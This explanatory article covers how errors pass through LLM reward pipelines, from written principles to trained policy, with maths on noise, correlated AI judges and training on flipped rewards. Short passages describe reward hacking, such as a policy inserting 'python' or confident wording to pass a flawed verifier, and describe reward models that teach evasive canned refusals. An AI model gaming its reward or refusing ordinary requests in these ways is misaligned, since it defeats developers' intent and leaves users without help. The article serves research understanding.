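# Whether errors compound or cancel across the stages of a reward pipeline

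## What is a reward pipeline, and what counts as an error in it?

Developers build a large language model in two broad phases. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a large body of text, which gives it knowledge and many writing habits but doesn't prepare it for a particular task. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. Much of post-training works by reward, which means that the model writes responses, something scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Researchers call the model in training the *policy* because, mathematically, it is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt.

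The people who decide what good behaviour is rarely score responses themselves. They write down principles, and a human or an AI model applies them to particular responses. A separate model often learns to imitate these judgements, because it can score millions of responses cheaply, and the policy learns from its scores. This chain from intention to trained policy is a *reward pipeline*. *Reward Generalization in RLHF* (Qiu, Zeng et al., 2025) likens it to compression. The scoring model holds human preferences in condensed form, and the policy has to reconstruct them. Every stage introduces errors, and researchers disagree about whether these cancel or compound before they reach the policy.

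### One prompt through the chain

Reward pipelines that start from written principles originated with *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic. The usual method at the time, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), needed tens of thousands of human labels. *Constitutional AI* replaced the human labels for harmfulness with 16 short principles.

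One of their example prompts asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The initial model had been trained only to be helpful, so it complied and recommended an invented app. The researchers had it criticise and rewrite such replies to follow the principles, then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewrites. The result was the *base policy*, the model before reward training starts. Suppose the base policy answers the wifi prompt twice. Response A declines and explains that breaking into the network invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. Response B says only that it can't answer.

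At the principles stage, designers turn an intention into text, and the typical mistake is to leave something out. Under one of the 16 principles, the judge picks the less harmful response and prefers what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say. In earlier work, Anthropic had asked its crowdworkers only for the more harmless response. By that standard B is at least as good as A, although the designers wanted A. Bai and colleagues think this instruction, which the raters may have followed exactly, probably produced a lot of data favouring evasive answers, and that their earlier reward model learned from it to reward evasiveness. The policies they trained that way often gave canned refusals on sensitive subjects.

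The judge takes the principle, the prompt and both responses, and returns a preference. In Constitutional AI, the judge is a language model that answers a multiple-choice question, with one principle drawn at random for each comparison. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to each option, so a label could be 80% for A rather than simply A. Both human and AI judges have weaknesses. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists several biases in preference data, including too much weight on a response's opening, length, formatting and agreement with the user. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that mid-sized AI judges often struggle to follow complex instructions, and describes a remedy in which the judge is first trained on the median verdict of several stronger models.

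The judgements form a dataset in which each entry holds a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. Bai and colleagues combined 182,831 AI-labelled comparisons for harmlessness with 135,296 human-labelled ones for helpfulness. The error at this stage is typically a loss of information. Raters may mark the strength of a preference on an eight-point scale, but reward-model training commonly keeps only which response won. Lambert points out that "chosen" means better than the alternative shown, not necessarily good. If both replies to the wifi prompt had explained how to break in, one of them would still have entered the data as the chosen response.

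A *reward model* learns from this dataset to score any response to any prompt with a single number. Its typical error is poor extrapolation, because it has to score responses unlike any in the comparisons. Bai and colleagues warn that reward model scores become less calibrated at the high end, which is where training pushes the policy.

Some tasks can replace the reward model with a *verifier*, an automatic check that marks a response right or wrong. This works for arithmetic but not for the wifi question, which has no answer key. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) train models on problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can compare the final answer with 79.637 and return 1 or 0. Verifiers also make errors. Unit tests rarely cover every case, so broken code can pass, and an answer matcher may reject a correct result because of its formatting.

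The last stage is the policy, which takes in scores and produces new behaviour. It can overdo the behaviour that earned the reward. When Bai and colleagues trained their policies for too long, the policies became too harsh with people who asked harmful questions, or added stock comfort to most replies, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

### How laboratories build these chains now

The written principles have become longer and are used in more ways. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles with a long document that explains the reasons behind them. It uses the document at several stages of training, and its model Claude generates training data from it, including rankings of possible responses. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI describes a comparable text as a target for training and evaluation, but acknowledges that production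 models do not fully match it. OpenAI says this is partly because training can inadvertently teach behaviour inconsistent with the document, and because a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons.

A *rubric* is a principle narrowed to fit one prompt or one kind of task. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's evaluations, which measure models and do not train them. A developer has told the model to reply with one haiku and nothing else, and a user asks for three. Under the rubric, only a single haiku complies. An AI grader scores the response from 1 to 7 five times, and the median score determines the verdict. When a rubric's verdict on a test response disagreed with a human label, reviewers checked whether the fault lay in the rubric, the grader's reading of it, or the human label. A raw disagreement rate does not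 distinguish between these errors.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes scores based on human feedback, verifiable rewards, and rubrics, where an AI judge checks each criterion separately and combines the results into one number. None is clearly best. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes that preference-based reward models apply broadly but can be opaque, while verifiable rewards are reliable but need outcomes a machine can check.

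*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one current combination of reward methods. DeepSeek scores easy-to-check tasks with rule-based verifiers or test cases. For the rest, it replaced the conventional reward model, which outputs only a number, with rubrics and a *generative* reward model, which reasons in text before it scores. The policy network itself serves as this reward model, and DeepSeek trains its judging and answering together. According to the report, this makes the scoring highly robust. However, a blind spot in the network could affect both its answers and its judgments, which makes it harder to assume that the stages err independently.

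### From comparisons to a policy

To turn comparisons into scores, one needs an assumption about how scores produce preferences. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

P(A beats B) = exp(r(x,A)) / [exp(r(x,A)) + exp(r(x,B))]

where x is the prompt and r(x,A) is the score of response A. Only the gap between the scores matters. With no gap each response wins half the time; a gap of 1 gives the better response about 73% of the wins, and a gap of 3 about 95%. The model therefore expects judges to disagree with the scores fairly often when two responses are close. To fit a reward model, developers look for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

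Training the policy is then a trade-off between earning reward and staying near the base policy:

maximise over π: E[r(x,y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π0)

Here π is the policy, π0 is the base policy, y is a response that π writes to the prompt x, and E is the average over prompts and responses. KL(π ‖ π0), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from π0. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of π(y|x)/π0(y|x). β is the optimisation strength, and a larger β means a weaker penalty and a harder push toward reward. (Rafailov and colleagues use β for the weight of the penalty, which is the inverse.) The penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only on responses like those it learned from.

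The objective is still used with newer kinds of reward. *SWE-Critix* (2026) uses it to train a judge of coding agents. The judge earns +1 when its yes-or-no verdict matches the unit test results and −1 when it does not, so it can learn to overlook any error the tests don't catch.

The trade-off has an exact solution:

π\*(y|x) = π0(y|x) · exp(β · r(x,y)) / Z(x)

The best policy π\* multiplies the base policy's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. Z(x) only rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the base policy explains its refusal of the wifi request (response A) 10% of the time and gives the bare refusal (B) the other 90%. If A scores 2 points higher, β = 1 raises A to 45% and β = 2 raises it to 86%. If the reward model has learned to favor evasiveness and scores B 2 points higher, β = 1 raises B from 90% to over 98%. The formula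 works the same way whether the scores are correct or mistaken. A response with zero probability under the base policy stays at zero whatever its score.

Practical methods only approximate π\*. *Best-of-N* involves no training. It draws N responses from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest reward, so a larger N means stronger optimisation. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes a common training algorithm, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), step by step. GRPO samples a group of responses to one prompt, scores each, subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then makes the above-average responses more likely and the others less likely. If one of four responses passes, it gets about +1.7 and the others get about −0.6 each. If all four pass, every response gets zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

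In an ideal case, the pipeline introduces no error. Qiu and colleagues prove that the policy's responses converge to those of an idealised human if the judges' noise has the Bradley-Terry form, there are enough comparisons to determine every gap in score, and the optimisation reaches its exact optimum. (Their objective rewards variety in the responses, whereas the one above penalises distance from π0.) The theorem does not cover judges with a consistent bias.

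### Kinds of error

Errors in a reward pipeline are measured against the *true reward*, the score a response would get if someone judged it exactly as the designers intend. Usually nobody can observe the true reward, so Egashira and colleagues restrict themselves to arithmetic, where they can compute it and track it alongside the reward the policy actually receives. For open-ended behaviour, the true reward may not be settled. OpenAI revises its Model Spec partly because reasonable readers disagree about what behaviour the same passage calls for.

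A *false positive* is a wrong response that earns a reward, and a *false negative* is a right response that earns none. The false positive rate is the share of wrong responses that earn a reward, and the false negative rate is the share of right responses that don't. Rad and colleagues combine the two rates in Youden's index, J, which is the true positive rate (the share of right responses that earn a reward) minus the false positive rate. J is 1 for a perfect check and 0 for an uninformative one.

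Error rates don't show what the errors depend on. A *random error* is one that, given the true reward, does not depend on the prompt or on any feature of the response. A grader that reverses one verdict in five at random makes such errors. The policy can't learn to exploit them, so the grader's error rates stay the same however the policy changes. A *systematic error* recurs whenever some feature is present, as when a grader passes any answer containing the word "Certainly". The two graders could have the same error rates on a fixed test set, but the policy can learn to write "Certainly" during training, which raises the second grader's false positive rate.

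Whether an error is systematic or random can depend on the scale considered. A quirk in the wording of one principle is systematic for every label that uses that principle. Across 16 principles drawn at random, the quirks may partly offset one another, but a quirk that all 16 share would remain. Bai and colleagues found that mixing principles gave a more robust reward model than relying on a single one.

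### What "errors compound" can mean

The claim that errors compound can mean any of three things, and experiments by Egashira and colleagues show how far these meanings can diverge.

Errors may weaken the reward signal. Good responses still score higher than bad ones on average, but by a smaller margin, so learning slows. When researchers randomly flipped a moderate share of the verifier's verdicts, training took longer but reached about the same accuracy.

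They may mean that a bias grows during training, so that a feature the judge slightly over-rewards becomes far more common in the policy's outputs. When a verifier accepted near-miss answers, the false positive rate rose to almost 1 within about 50 training steps. The model's real accuracy still improved, but it levelled off below that of a model trained with a clean verifier.

Or they may mean that the policy's true performance falls. When the verifier passed any answer containing the word "python", the model started writing code-like text with made-up outputs, and its accuracy dropped to nearly zero.

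There are three main views on what to expect from a real pipeline. The first is that mistakes at different stages are largely independent noise, which averages out over many examples and slows training more than it reduces quality. The second is that the stages share biases, which multiply from one stage to the next and are then amplified by optimisation. The third is that pretraining determines most of a model's behaviour, regardless of the rewards.

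## Does independent noise cancel as it passes along a chain?

The case for cancellation starts from the standard statistical result that independent errors partly cancel when averaged. Suppose a judge's score for a response is the true reward plus an error, and the errors average zero. Their typical size is the standard deviation, σ, and their variance is σ². When n judges score the same response independently, the variances add, so the sum of their errors has variance nσ². Averaging divides the sum by n and its variance by n², so the average score has an error variance of σ²/n and a typical error of σ/√n. Averaging four judges' scores halves the typical error, and averaging a hundred reduces it to a tenth.

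People also rely on averaging to reduce noise outside machine learning. The international guide to measurement uncertainty, JCGM (2008), includes an example with 20 readings of one temperature. The readings have a standard deviation of 1.49 °C, but their average is uncertain by only 0.33 °C. In an interview excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman expects that having 12 underwriters assess the same risk would eliminate the noise in the price but leave the bias. By the formula, the noise would fall to about 29% of its size rather than disappear.

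A policy learns from far more than 12 judgements. Suppose that refusals with an explanation deserve 1 point more than bare refusals, and that a judge's typical error is 10 points. A single score is then almost useless for detecting the difference. But if the judge scores 10,000 responses of each kind, each average has a typical error of 0.1 points, and the 1-point difference is easy to detect. Real preference datasets, such as the one used for Constitutional AI, are larger still. On this argument, the reliability of any one label matters little.

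### Averaging shrinks errors, but chaining adds them

The σ²/n result applies to judgements made in parallel, but each stage of a pipeline works on the previous stage's output. If every stage adds its own error to its input, the output of K stages contains the sum of all K errors. If the errors are independent, their sum has a variance of Kσ² and a typical size of σ√K.

With four stages and σ = 1, the typical error at the end is 2, twice that of a single stage. It would be 4 if every error pointed the same way, but some errors push the score up and others push it down. Averaging four independent judgements would have given a typical error of 0.5. Partial offsetting slows the growth of the error along a chain, but each new stage still adds to it.

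JCGM gives a more general rule, which weights each error by how strongly the final output responds to it and then adds the squares. Squaring makes the worst stage dominate. If one stage has a typical error of 3 and three others have errors of 1, the total is about 3.5. Removing one of the small errors lowers the total only to 3.3, whereas halving the large one lowers it to 2.3.

If the whole chain runs N times, with new errors at every stage each time, the average result has variance Kσ²/N. A reward pipeline has perhaps four or five stages, while N can be in the hundreds of thousands, so the growth in variance along the chain would hardly matter. This is the strongest form of the cancellation argument. Its arithmetic is correct, but its assumptions are problematic, starting with independence.

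### Errors that stages or judges share

Let ρ be the correlation between any two errors, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. A sum of K errors now has K variances plus K(K − 1) covariances of ρσ² each, which gives

variance of a sum of K errors = Kσ²[1 + (K − 1)ρ]

Dividing by n² for an average of n judgements gives

variance of an average of n judgements = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

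The second term in the brackets vanishes as n grows, but the first does not. However many judges there are, the variance can't fall below ρσ². With σ = 1, the typical errors are:

| Correlation ρ | Sum over four stages | Average of four judgements | Average of unlimited judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3.16 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

At ρ = 0.5, the first four judges achieve most of what any number of judges could.

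If every stage adds the same bias b, then K stages add Kb, and averaging over runs does not reduce this total. In a single run of a short chain, a small bias can be hard to notice because the noise is larger. With four stages, b = 0.1 and σ = 1, the total bias is 0.4 and the typical random error is 2. Averaging 10,000 independent runs reduces the random error to 0.02 but leaves the bias at 0.4. A policy trained on large amounts of data is therefore still affected by the bias after the noise has averaged out.

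*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured ρ, the correlation between two judges' errors, for nine language models from seven model families. In the main task, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the answer key was the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average ρ was 0.39. A panel of n correlated judges is worth n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent ones, so these nine were worth about 2.2, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

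People who use such panels usually have the Condorcet jury theorem in mind. Under this theorem, if voters are independent and each is right more often than not, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the panel grows. Kohli simulated independent judges with the same individual error patterns as the real ones, and the simulated panel was about 94% accurate. The real panel reached 72.0%, and its best single member reached 71.8%. When all nine real judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent.

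Some items are hard for every judge, but this explained little of the shortfall. When Kohli sorted items into three groups by how much the human annotators disagreed, the groups accounted for only 6.8% of it. The panel was also worth only about two independent judges on RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two responses and the correct choice is fixed, so the shortfall doesn't arise only from treating a majority view as the right answer.

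Choosing judges from different companies didn't remove the correlation either. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60, perhaps because models share much of their pretraining. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may differ. Human panels did better. Kohli estimates that ten annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, though the estimate treats annotators as interchangeable.

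A single verifier's errors can also be correlated across the responses it scores, so GRPO's group average may smooth out fewer mistakes than developers often assume. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, tested this on 24,998 groups of eight answers to maths problems, written by a small Qwen model. The correlation between verifier errors within a group was 0.53, so averaging eight answers reduced the noise only as much as averaging 1.7 answers with independent errors would. The correlation was close to zero for answers with units attached and 0.69 for answers containing square roots, which suggests that the form of the answer matters. Some of the correlation may only reflect prompt difficulty, since a hard prompt can raise the error rate for the whole group. Xin did not separate the two causes.

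### When the signal is only right or wrong

Many stages send the next stage a verdict instead of a score. An error then flips the verdict, and the useful quantity is Youden's index, J, the true positive rate (TPR) minus the false positive rate (FPR).

Take two stages in a row, where the second sees only the verdict of the first. A right response leaves the first stage marked "right" with probability TPR₁. The chance that it also leaves the second stage marked "right" is FPR₂ + J₂ × TPR₁. For a wrong response, the chance is FPR₂ + J₂ × FPR₁. Subtracting one from the other gives the J of the whole chain:

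J = J₂ × (TPR₁ − FPR₁) = J₁ × J₂

The same result follows from matrices. A stage's *confusion matrix* lists the probability of each verdict for each kind of input. Its rows are (TPR, 1 − TPR) and (FPR, 1 − FPR), and its determinant is TPR × (1 − FPR) − (1 − TPR) × FPR = TPR − FPR, or J. Chaining stages multiplies their matrices, which multiplies their determinants and therefore their J values. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, traces the use of this determinant in reinforcement learning to *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018).

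If four stages each flip 10% of verdicts at random, each stage has J = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the chain has J = 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. Because the flips are symmetric, the share of wrong final verdicts is (1 − J)/2, or about 30%.

Independent noise cancels in some cases. *Proportional Fair Coding for Wireless Mesh Networks* (2012), which concerns data sent across several noisy links, uses the fact that a bit arrives wrong only if it is flipped an odd number of times. In the four-stage chain, the verdict is flipped at least once in 34% of cases. In about 5% of all cases, it is flipped two or four times and arrives correct. So roughly one in seven verdicts that are flipped at least once still arrive correct.

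The signal keeps its direction as long as every stage is better than guessing. A product of positive numbers is positive, so right responses still earn more reward on average than wrong ones. Rad and colleagues prove, for an idealised version of GRPO, that the sign of J determines whether wrong answers become rarer or come to dominate. Training experiments with randomly flipped rewards are mostly consistent with this, within limits.

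Noise from the chain increases the amount of data needed for learning. Wang and colleagues prove that, for a simple learning algorithm that corrects for known error rates, this amount grows at most in proportion to 1/J². For the four-stage chain, where J = 0.41, that is a factor of about six, compared with 1.6 for a single stage. The factor is exact if the aim is to estimate how often a policy answers a prompt correctly and the true rate is one half. If the true rate is one in ten, the same four stages increase the data needed about fifteenfold, because clean verdicts would vary little and the flips add a lot of variation. Ten stages would reduce J to 0.11 and raise the factor from six to about 87. The signal would still point in the right direction, but few training runs could collect enough data to use it.

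### Votes along the way

Engineers can stop this decay by building averaging into the chain. *Simple Coding Techniques for Many-Hop Relaying* (Ling and Scarlett, 2021) studies a single bit sent through a long line of relays, where each link flips the bit with probability p. If the relays only forward what they receive and p is 1/48 (about 2%), the bit that arrives after 100 links is wrong 49% of the time, barely better than a coin toss.

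In this scheme, the sender repeats the bit many times and most relays just forward it. Every fourth relay takes a majority vote over three received bits and sends the result three times. Every sixteenth relay does the same with nine bits, in three blocks of three, and the pattern continues at higher levels. If a block fails with probability ε on one segment, it fails somewhere on four segments with probability at most 4ε. A majority vote over three blocks fails only if at least two of them fail, which happens with probability at most 3 × (4ε)² = 48ε². When ε is at most 1/48, 48ε² is at most ε, so the error never grows from one level to the next. For a chain of any length, the final error stays below 1/12.

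Noise still slows the scheme down. Ling and Scarlett prove that no method can move a bit reliably along the line faster than (1 − 2p)² links per time step. Since 1 − 2p is the J of one link, this limit is the same J² that determines how much data is needed.

The final error also depends on where the votes take place. Suppose each of the four stages with 10% flips gets three judgements instead of one. If three separate chains run to the end and a majority vote decides the outcome, the final error falls from 30% to 21%. If each stage takes a majority vote before passing the verdict on, the final error falls to 10%. Both arrangements use twelve judgements, but the second removes errors before they can combine.

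Voting only at the end also works if there are enough chains. *The Binary-Symmetric Parallel-Relay Network* (2010) shows that the error rate of a majority vote over K parallel routes is at most exp[−2K(½ − p)²], where p is now the error rate of each route. With p = 30%, a vote over fifty independent runs of the whole chain would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

A reward pipeline can reproduce only part of this. Sampling several verdicts from an AI judge is easy; the OpenAI grader, for example, scores each response five times. Obtaining fifty independent sets of principles or fifty independently trained reward models is much harder. Five verdicts from the same model also share that model's consistent errors.

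### Errors that really do cancel

Two errors can also cancel each other. Suppose a script mixes up the chosen and rejected responses, so that 90% of labels are reversed and J is −0.8. If the training code contains a similar mistake, also with a J of −0.8, the chain's J is (−0.8) × (−0.8) = +0.64, and the policy learns in the right direction. Fixing only one of the bugs would change the chain's J to −0.64 and train the policy to do the opposite of what was intended.

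Opposite biases can offset each other in the same way. If the judges overrate an extra hundred words by 1 point and the reward model underrates them by 1 point, length has no net effect on the score. This lasts only if the two biases match in size at every length the policy might try. If the judges' overrating shrinks after 500 words and the reward model's underrating does not, the biases no longer cancel for longer answers. Here too, improving only one stage makes the result worse.

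Such offsets may be common, since the biases of different stages need not point in the same direction. Suppose four stages each have a bias of size b on some feature, and a coin toss decides the direction of each. The biases cancel exactly in 6 of the 16 possible cases, and all four agree in only 2. The average size of the total is 1.5b, well below the maximum of 4b, which is a fair reason not to assume the worst. But each pipeline gets only one set of tosses per feature, and there are many features, such as length, formatting and agreement with the user. The chance that the biases cancel exactly on five unrelated features at once is about 0.7%. These figures also assume that the stages' biases are independent, which may not be true if the stages learned from similar data.

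Errors cancel reliably when a pipeline is designed to make them cancel, and pipelines already contain several examples of this. Kohli found that all nine judges favoured whichever response came first in a pair, despite instructions not to. The RewardBench tests therefore randomised the order. If a judge sees each pair in both orders, each response gets the advantage once and the bias cancels.

Comparing two scores removes the error they share. The difference between them has an error variance of 2σ²(1 − ρ), so correlation helps here. When ρ = 1, the shared error disappears, which is why a judge who scores everything 2 points too high does no harm to a preference label. GRPO benefits similarly from subtracting the group's average. As Gupta and Joshi show, a wrong response receives an average reward of FPR and a right one receives FPR + J. Subtraction removes the shared FPR and leaves the gap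 of J. It also limits the damage in some of the correlated groups that Xin observed. If a verifier rejects a group of eight right answers, the policy learns nothing from that prompt, rather than learning something false.

Designers can also correct an error they have measured. JCGM advises correcting known systematic effects instead of just quoting a wider margin of uncertainty. Wang and colleagues do this for flipped rewards. In the four-stage example, their formula replaces an observed "right" with a reward of 1.72 and an observed "wrong" with −0.72. Averaged over the flips, a right response then receives exactly 1 and a wrong one 0. The correction makes individual rewards noisier and fails as J approaches zero. It also requires knowing the error rates and assumes they are the same for every response.

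### What the argument needs

Noise averages out only if the errors are independent, the pipeline draws them many times, and they don't depend on features of the response. Measurements by Kohli and Xin give reason to doubt that errors are independent, at least among AI judges and within groups of answers.

Only some stages allow repeated draws. Developers can collect thousands of new labels, but they write one set of principles and often train one reward model. A fixed reward model gives the same response the same score every time. Suppose that two of the four stages make their errors once and the other two make new ones on every run, with σ = 1 at each stage. A single run has a typical error of 2, and averaging over more runs cannot reduce it below √2, or about 1.4. Any two runs share half of their error variance, so this is the ρσ² floor again, applied to the whole chain. Reward model errors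 that are unrelated from one prompt to the next may still partly average out across prompts, but an error in the principles that applies to every prompt will not.

Dependence on features can make a chain look better than it is. Suppose two stages each accept every right answer and 10% of wrong ones, and the chain marks an answer "right" if either stage accepts it. If their mistakes are independent, the chain accepts 19% of wrong answers and its J is 0.81. Now suppose both stages read the response and accept the same 10% of wrong answers, the ones that sound most confident. The chain then accepts only 10% of wrong answers, and its J is 0.90. On a fixed test set, the shared weakness looks like an improvement. But if the policy learns to sound confident in every wrong answer, the chain accepts all of them and J falls to zero.

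## How well do models learn when rewards are wrong at random?

As long as J stays above zero, random errors weaken the reward signal but don't reverse it. With enough training the policy might reach the same accuracy as it would with perfect rewards, or it might settle at a lower one. Rad and colleagues predict that it eventually reaches the same accuracy, based on a model of GRPO simple enough to work through by hand.

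### An equation for wrong answers

Each of the policy's possible responses to a given prompt is either right or wrong, and p is the probability that it gives a wrong one. Training changes p indirectly, by changing its logit z, where p = 1/(1 + e^−z).

On average, one GRPO step changes z in proportion to

p(1 − p) × (average score of wrong responses − average score of right responses)

where the scores are GRPO's normalised rewards. The factor p(1 − p) is small when the policy is nearly always right or nearly always wrong, because there is little to compare. A change in z then moves p by p(1 − p) times as much, so the same factor enters twice. The gap in average reward between right and wrong responses is J, and dividing by the standard deviation, σ(p), turns it into J/σ(p). The result is

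dp/dt = −η · (J/σ(p)) · p²(1 − p)²

where t is training time and η is the learning rate. If q = TPR − Jp is the share of all responses that earn a reward, then σ(p) = √(q(1 − q)).

Every factor after the minus sign except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether wrong answers die out or take over. When J = 0, the policy drifts with no push in either direction.

The size of J affects only how fast the policy learns, which Rad and colleagues sum up as "rate, not fate". Suppose a verifier flips 30% of its verdicts, which is about the error rate of a chain of four stages that each flip 10%. By this equation, a policy that starts with 10% accuracy on a prompt takes about three times as long to reach 90% as it would with clean rewards. With 40% flips, it takes about six times as long. In both cases, it keeps improving towards 100%.

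The equation describes the average update, as if every group were infinitely large. With groups of eight, real updates vary around that average, and the variation doesn't shrink when J does. Developers then need larger groups or smaller steps to keep the noise from hiding the average update, so the data required can grow with 1/J², although the time in the equation grows only with about 1/J. The prediction also assumes that the policy sometimes gets the prompt right, that the error rates stay fixed, and that there is no KL penalty.

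### A test on Python problems

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems. They took the verdicts of unit tests as the truth and flipped them at chosen rates. The model solved about 12.8% of 594 held-out problems before training. After two passes through the data, averaged over five runs per setting, it solved:

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved |
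|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The change of direction at J = 0 is clear, and the gains are roughly proportional to J. The run at J = 0.7 achieved 73% of the clean run's improvement, and the two at J = 0.3 averaged 31%. Slower learning would produce this pattern after a fixed number of steps, but so would a lower eventual accuracy. Because accuracy was still rising when training stopped, Rad and colleagues say they are agnostic about where the runs would have ended.

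The model collapsed much faster at J = −0.1 than the equation predicts. A signal that weak should have changed the model at about a fifteenth of the clean run's speed. Rad and colleagues suggest that a failing model may write longer responses, which hit the length limit and receive no reward even when they would have been right. Those extra false negatives would lower J further. A verifier with J only just above zero is therefore risky to train on.

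At J = 0.3, false positives harm learning more than false negatives do. Rad and colleagues read this as support for their theory, but their formulas for late training imply that false negatives do more harm. Once nearly all answers are right, the remaining error shrinks as 1/t² if the verifier makes no false negatives, but only as 1/t if it makes some.

The early part of training offers a better explanation. When right answers are rare and the verifier passes no wrong ones, rewards are also rare, so σ(p) is small and dividing by it gives each reward more weight. For a prompt with 12.8% accuracy, the equation implies that the policy learns 2.3 times as fast from the verifier with only false negatives. With groups of eight, as in this experiment, the ratio falls to about 1.25 because most groups contain no reward and provide no learning signal. The ranking could reverse in a run that comes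 close to full accuracy.

### How much noise larger models survive

In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, moderate random flips delayed training but did not change final accuracy much, which fits the prediction. A more demanding test with larger models, reported by Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, also fits it. They inverted the rewards on a random share of maths questions, so that wrong answers earned the reward and right ones earned nothing. The models were trained with PPO, an older algorithm that trains a second network to estimate the expected reward instead of comparing responses within a group.

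Gupta and Joshi report results for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems. With rewards inverted on 40% of questions, the model's score rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. At 50%, where J averages zero, the model failed to learn. The starting score is so low that part of the gain probably came from learning to present answers in the expected form, but the noisy run still finished less than 4 points below the clean one.

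The effect is smaller than we would expect from the one-prompt equation. J is −1 on every inverted question and +1 on the rest, so a policy that learned each question separately would get worse on 40% of them. Skills learned on the clean questions must have carried over to the inverted ones.

Llama-3.1-8B did much worse in the same study. It collapsed with 30% of questions inverted, although an average J of 0.4 predicts only slower learning. A developer therefore can't use J alone to predict whether a given model will collapse.

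How errors are distributed within a group also matters. Gupta and Joshi report a coding study in which flipping the rewards for whole groups, at rates up to 15%, left the best score within 2 points of the clean run, while flipping just 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. This is likely because the policy learns nothing from a group of eight wrong answers if all of them pass by mistake, but if only one passes, that answer gets a score of about +2.6 and the policy learns to repeat it.

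### How a KL penalty turns a delay into a loss

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, found much larger losses from random noise. They flipped the reward for each response independently and trained small models for a fixed number of epochs with a KL penalty. Most runs used Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by their standard deviation. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and on the harder MATH benchmark. The last column shows the effect of correcting the rewards for the known error rates.

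| Model and benchmark | Clean | J = 0.7 | J = 0.3 | J = 0.3, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3% | 69.4% | 62.2% | 68.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7% | 59.8% | 50.2% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 48.9% | 39.7% | 34.2% | 39.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8% | 51.0% | 52.6% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2% | 39.5% | 24.9% | 31.6% |

Without correction, losses ranged from 0.2 points (Llama-3.2-3B at J = 0.3) to 30.7 points (Llama-3.2-1B at J = 0.1) across all the Dr. GRPO settings tested.

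The KL penalty explains part of this. With clean rewards, the best policy under this penalty multiplies the base policy's odds of a right answer by exp(β). Random flips shrink the average reward gap between right and wrong answers from 1 to J, which reduces that factor to exp(βJ).

If the base policy is right half the time and β = 3, training with clean rewards raises its accuracy to 95%, but training at J = 0.4 raises it only to 77%. More training doesn't help, because the optimal policy for that objective is right 77% of the time. Weakening the penalty by raising β to 7.5 restores the 95%. In this setting, random noise has the same effect on the final policy as lowering the optimisation strength.

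El Mansouri and colleagues prove the corresponding result for GRPO itself. With a fixed penalty, random flips strictly lower the final accuracy, but it stays above the base policy's. Rad and colleagues reach the same conclusion when they add a penalty to their equation. Their "rate, not fate" result holds without the penalty, which they switched off in their experiments.

The corrected runs roughly show how much the penalty matters. In Dr. GRPO, the correction amounts to multiplying the reward by 1/J, which would restore the clean end point if the penalty were the only problem. For the four models that lost a lot at J = 0.3, it recovered only between a quarter and a half of what they had lost. Some of the rest was presumably due to noise that a fixed number of epochs couldn't average out.

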